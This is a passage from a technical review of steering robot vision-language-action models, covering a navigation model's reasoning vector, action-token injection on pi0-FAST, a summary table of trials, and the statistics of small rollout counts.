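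Swann and colleagues also tested object choice on DROID hardware, using their sparse features and an empty instruction. This test is easier in one respect than redirecting a robot that has been told what to do, because the steering doesn't have to override an instruction. However, an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar input for the model.

### Switching on written reasoning in a navigation robot

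*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tested a vector that came entirely from simulation. The study used AwareVLN, a model that receives camera images and a route description and chooses among forward, left, right and stop. Like the models in the other trials, AwareVLN has a vision-language model as its backbone, but it has no arm to control. Before some actions, it writes brief reasoning about where it is and what comes next.

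In simulation, the model did this on 12% of its calls. With a fisheye camera mounted lower down, as on the physical robot, the rate fell to 3%. Makowski and colleagues recorded activations from one layer at the model's first output token, and subtracted the average for calls without reasoning from the average for calls with it. Adding this vector brought the reasoning back:

| Strength | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
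|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The effect varies smoothly with steering strength and the random vector does nothing, so the direction controls whether the model reasons. These results don't show whether reasoning helps it navigate.

The physical robot experiment covered eight scenes and twelve instructions. The robot always started unsteered. If it took a wrong turn without correcting itself, or got stuck in a loop, the operator declared a failure and switched on the steering vector at a strength of 3. The unsteered robot succeeded in 37.2% of trials. Steering after failures rescued 59.3% of the failed runs, raising the success rate to 74.4%. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which 16 succeeded unsteered and steering rescued 16 of the 27 failures.

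The comparison is between a single attempt and an attempt followed by a steered rescue if it fails, so the second success rate can't be lower than the first. The natural control is to let a failed robot continue unsteered for as long as the steered one gets, but Makowski and colleagues report no such runs. If these continuations succeeded as often as first attempts, they would rescue ten of the 27 failures and bring the overall success rate to 60% without steering.

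That is probably generous, since the failed runs are likely to be the harder ones and a robot in a loop tends to stay in it. Sixteen rescues are also more than ten, but the 95% interval for 16 out of 27 is about 41% to 75%, and its lower end is not far above 37%. A random vector would have been a useful second control on the hardware, because almost any disturbance might knock the robot out of a loop. The group ran random vectors only in simulation, where they measured how often the model reasons.

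The human operator also helped in these trials by noticing that the robot had gone wrong, which is a large part of recovering. Makowski and colleagues acknowledge this and want future systems to trigger the steering themselves. Steering from the start in a random half of the trials could avoid the problem.

The model chooses between reasoning and acting at its first output token, so one could presumably force it to start with the token that opens a piece of reasoning. This may work as well as the vector, in which case the vector is a more complicated way to set the first token.

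In the same study, the group tested value vectors for directions of travel on another navigation model, DualVLN, in simulation. Promoting "left" and suppressing "right" raised left turns by 7.8% and cut right turns by 3.0%. Promoting "forward" and suppressing "turn" cut left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. Because this effect is so uneven and comes from five episodes, it may be mostly noise. The group didn't try these vectors on the robot.

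### Editing the action tokens instead

Setting part of a model's output is a more direct way to send an arm in a certain direction than intervening on the hidden layers. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) does this with pi0-FAST on the DROID platform, without fine-tuning, and lets the model generate the rest of the output.

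A user presses one of six keys, for left, right, forward, back, up or down. Software converts the key into a gripper velocity, then into joint velocities, and fills a chunk of ten commands with them. The FAST tokenizer translates this chunk into action tokens, and the first few go into the model's output as if the model had generated them. The model then generates the remaining tokens based on the inserted ones, the images and the instruction.

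Chan and Kao measured the trade-off in how many tokens to inject, using four blocks placed around a bowl. The instruction was to pick up "the block", and one second of injected movement at 1 m/s was meant to determine which one. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the gripper travelled.

| Tokens injected | Picked the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
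| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

One user-controlled token is too few to steer the arm, but with two or more it goes where the user wants. The path gets longer as the user controls more tokens, from about 1.5 times the straight-line distance with two to nearly 1.8 times with six. The arm often overshot the block. The percentages are all consistent with 16 trials per row, in which case 94% would mean one miss.

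They then injected two tokens at later positions in the sequence. The robot still picked up a block and put it in the bowl, but it followed the user's direction less and less. Chan and Kao conclude that the early tokens, which encode slow waves, determine the overall movement, and the later ones add detail. That is how FAST is built, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The injected chunk holds one constant velocity, and the cosine transform of a constant is zero for every wave except the slowest:

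Σ cos((π/H)(t + ½)k) = 0 for k = 1, …, H − 1, summed over the H commands of the chunk

The first few tokens contain all the information about the user's direction. The later tokens encode zeros, so injecting them only specifies that the movement has no fine detail, and it isn't surprising that this fails to steer the model. Injecting a movement that varies within the chunk would be a more informative test.

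The test most relevant to concept steering used a cube and a longer block in each of two colours, blue and green. Without help, pi0-FAST picked the wrong block every time for two of the four instructions, including "pick up the green cube". When the experimenter pushed the arm towards the right block during the rollout, pi0-FAST succeeded every time, with fewer than a quarter of the tokens coming from the experimenter.

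Seven users then tried two household tasks. In the first, they helped the robot put a banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time of successful attempts fell from 74 to 42 seconds, though the 74-second median covers only the 10% of attempts that succeeded without help. In the second, they helped it swap two sponges using a spare plate, which pi0-FAST can't do alone because it has no memory of where the sponges started. The score, which gives a third of a point for each correct move, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The unaided model never completed the swap.

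These gains include whatever the human contributes by watching. A fair baseline would have the same users control the robot with the same six keys and no model. Chan and Kao argue that fixed keyboard velocities alone would slam the drawer, whereas the model closes it gently because it predicts the later tokens from the image. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Unlike adding a vector to the hidden layers, token injection doesn't require labelled rollouts, choosing a layer or searching for a strength, and the user specifies the intervention in metres per second. It is closer to the action clipping that performed so well compared with steering in LIBERO, except that the model can adapt the rest of the action chunk to the values the user has fixed.

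The method needs action tokens, so it doesn't apply to pi0 or pi0.5 as it stands, although one could similarly fix part of an action chunk during the denoising steps. It can also express only movements. A user who wants the green cube has to see it and steer the robot towards it, whereas a working direction for "banana" would let the robot find the banana itself. Steering the hidden layers therefore has the most to offer for object choice and manner of grasping, provided that the vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

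### Which concepts carried over

The table collects the trials. "Extra training" means fine-tuning on demonstrations from the robot in question, beyond the published checkpoint.

| Trial | Robot and model | Extra training | Rollouts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues, height | UR5, pi0-FAST | 75 episodes at three heights | 10 per condition | unsteered, random vectors, prompts | "low" worked, "high" didn't |
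| Häon and colleagues, speed | UR5, pi0-FAST | 120 episodes at three speeds | 10, steered commands not executed | unsteered, random vectors, prompts | "slow" worked, "fast" didn't |
| Jin and colleagues, colour by value vectors | Mobile ALOHA, pi0.5 | chip-approach episodes | 10 per condition | random vectors, prompts | no better than random |
| Jin and colleagues, sparse features | Mobile ALOHA, pi0.5 | chip-approach episodes | number not given | unsteered | suppression kept the arm farther away |
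| Buurmeijer and colleagues, mug | DROID, pi0.5 | none | 50 per method | unsteered, prompts, value vectors | handle 14% → 74% |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues, blender | DROID, pi0.5 | none | 50 per method | unsteered, prompts, value vectors | banana 52% → 100% |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues, oven | DROID, pi0.5 | none | 50 per method | unsteered, prompts, value vectors | glass 48% → 100% |
| Makowski and colleagues, reasoning | mobile robot, AwareVLN | none | about 43 | unsteered first attempt | 37% → 74% |
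| Chan and Kao, token injection | DROID, pi0-FAST | none | seven users | model alone | drawer 10% → 73%, sponges 17% → 94% |

In every arm trial so far where steering along a hidden direction worked, it increased how often the robot did something that it already did sometimes or that was in its demonstrations. The "low" paths were in the data, and the unsteered robot grasped the handle in 14% of attempts. Steering can still fail when the robot is already capable of the behaviour. The robot at the chip table could approach either colour, but steering with value vectors failed to control which one it approached.

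The source of a direction seems to matter more than the concept it represents. Directions fitted to the robot's own outcomes worked in all three tasks. Directions chosen by the words associated with them worked for "low", "slow" and the glass bowl, did little or nothing for "high", "fast" and the two colours, and gave unclear gains for the banana and the handle. This is expected if those words describe a vector's meaning in the language model but only loosely describe its effect on the arm.

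The fitted directions are also the narrowest, because each comes from 50 rollouts of one task on one robot, and Buurmeijer and colleagues tested it on that same task. Nobody has tried the handle direction on a second mug or on a different object, such as a saucepan. Only the reasoning vector was transferred from a simulator to a physical robot, and it controls a habit of the text output, which hardly depends on friction or gripper shape. These studies did not test whether a direction for height or grasping found in LIBERO would work on a DROID arm.

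### How much fifty rollouts can establish

The main limitation of the negative results is the small number of trials. With ten rollouts per condition, a difference in height must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, so "high" may well have had an effect that Häon and colleagues couldn't detect. For a choice between two objects near even odds, 50 rollouts per method can reliably detect a gap of about 28 percentage points, while ten would require a gap of more than 60.

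Positive results can mislead as well, and a perfect score more than most. Suppose that the steered robot picks the banana with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of 50 bananas in 50 attempts is then

p⁵⁰

For p = 0.99 this is 61%, so a robot that takes the fork once in a hundred attempts would usually pass the test. For p = 0.95 it is 7.7%. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which a perfect score would still turn up one time in twenty:

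p⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

The result is compatible with any true rate between 94.2% and 100%. At the lower end, the robot would reach for the metal fork about once in 17 attempts, which is much better than every second attempt but still far too often for a kitchen. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

The interval accounts only for chance variation between trials with this table, fork and banana. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the robot would have to choose correctly 299 times in a row, and to show at least 99.9% it would have to do so nearly 3,000 times in a row.
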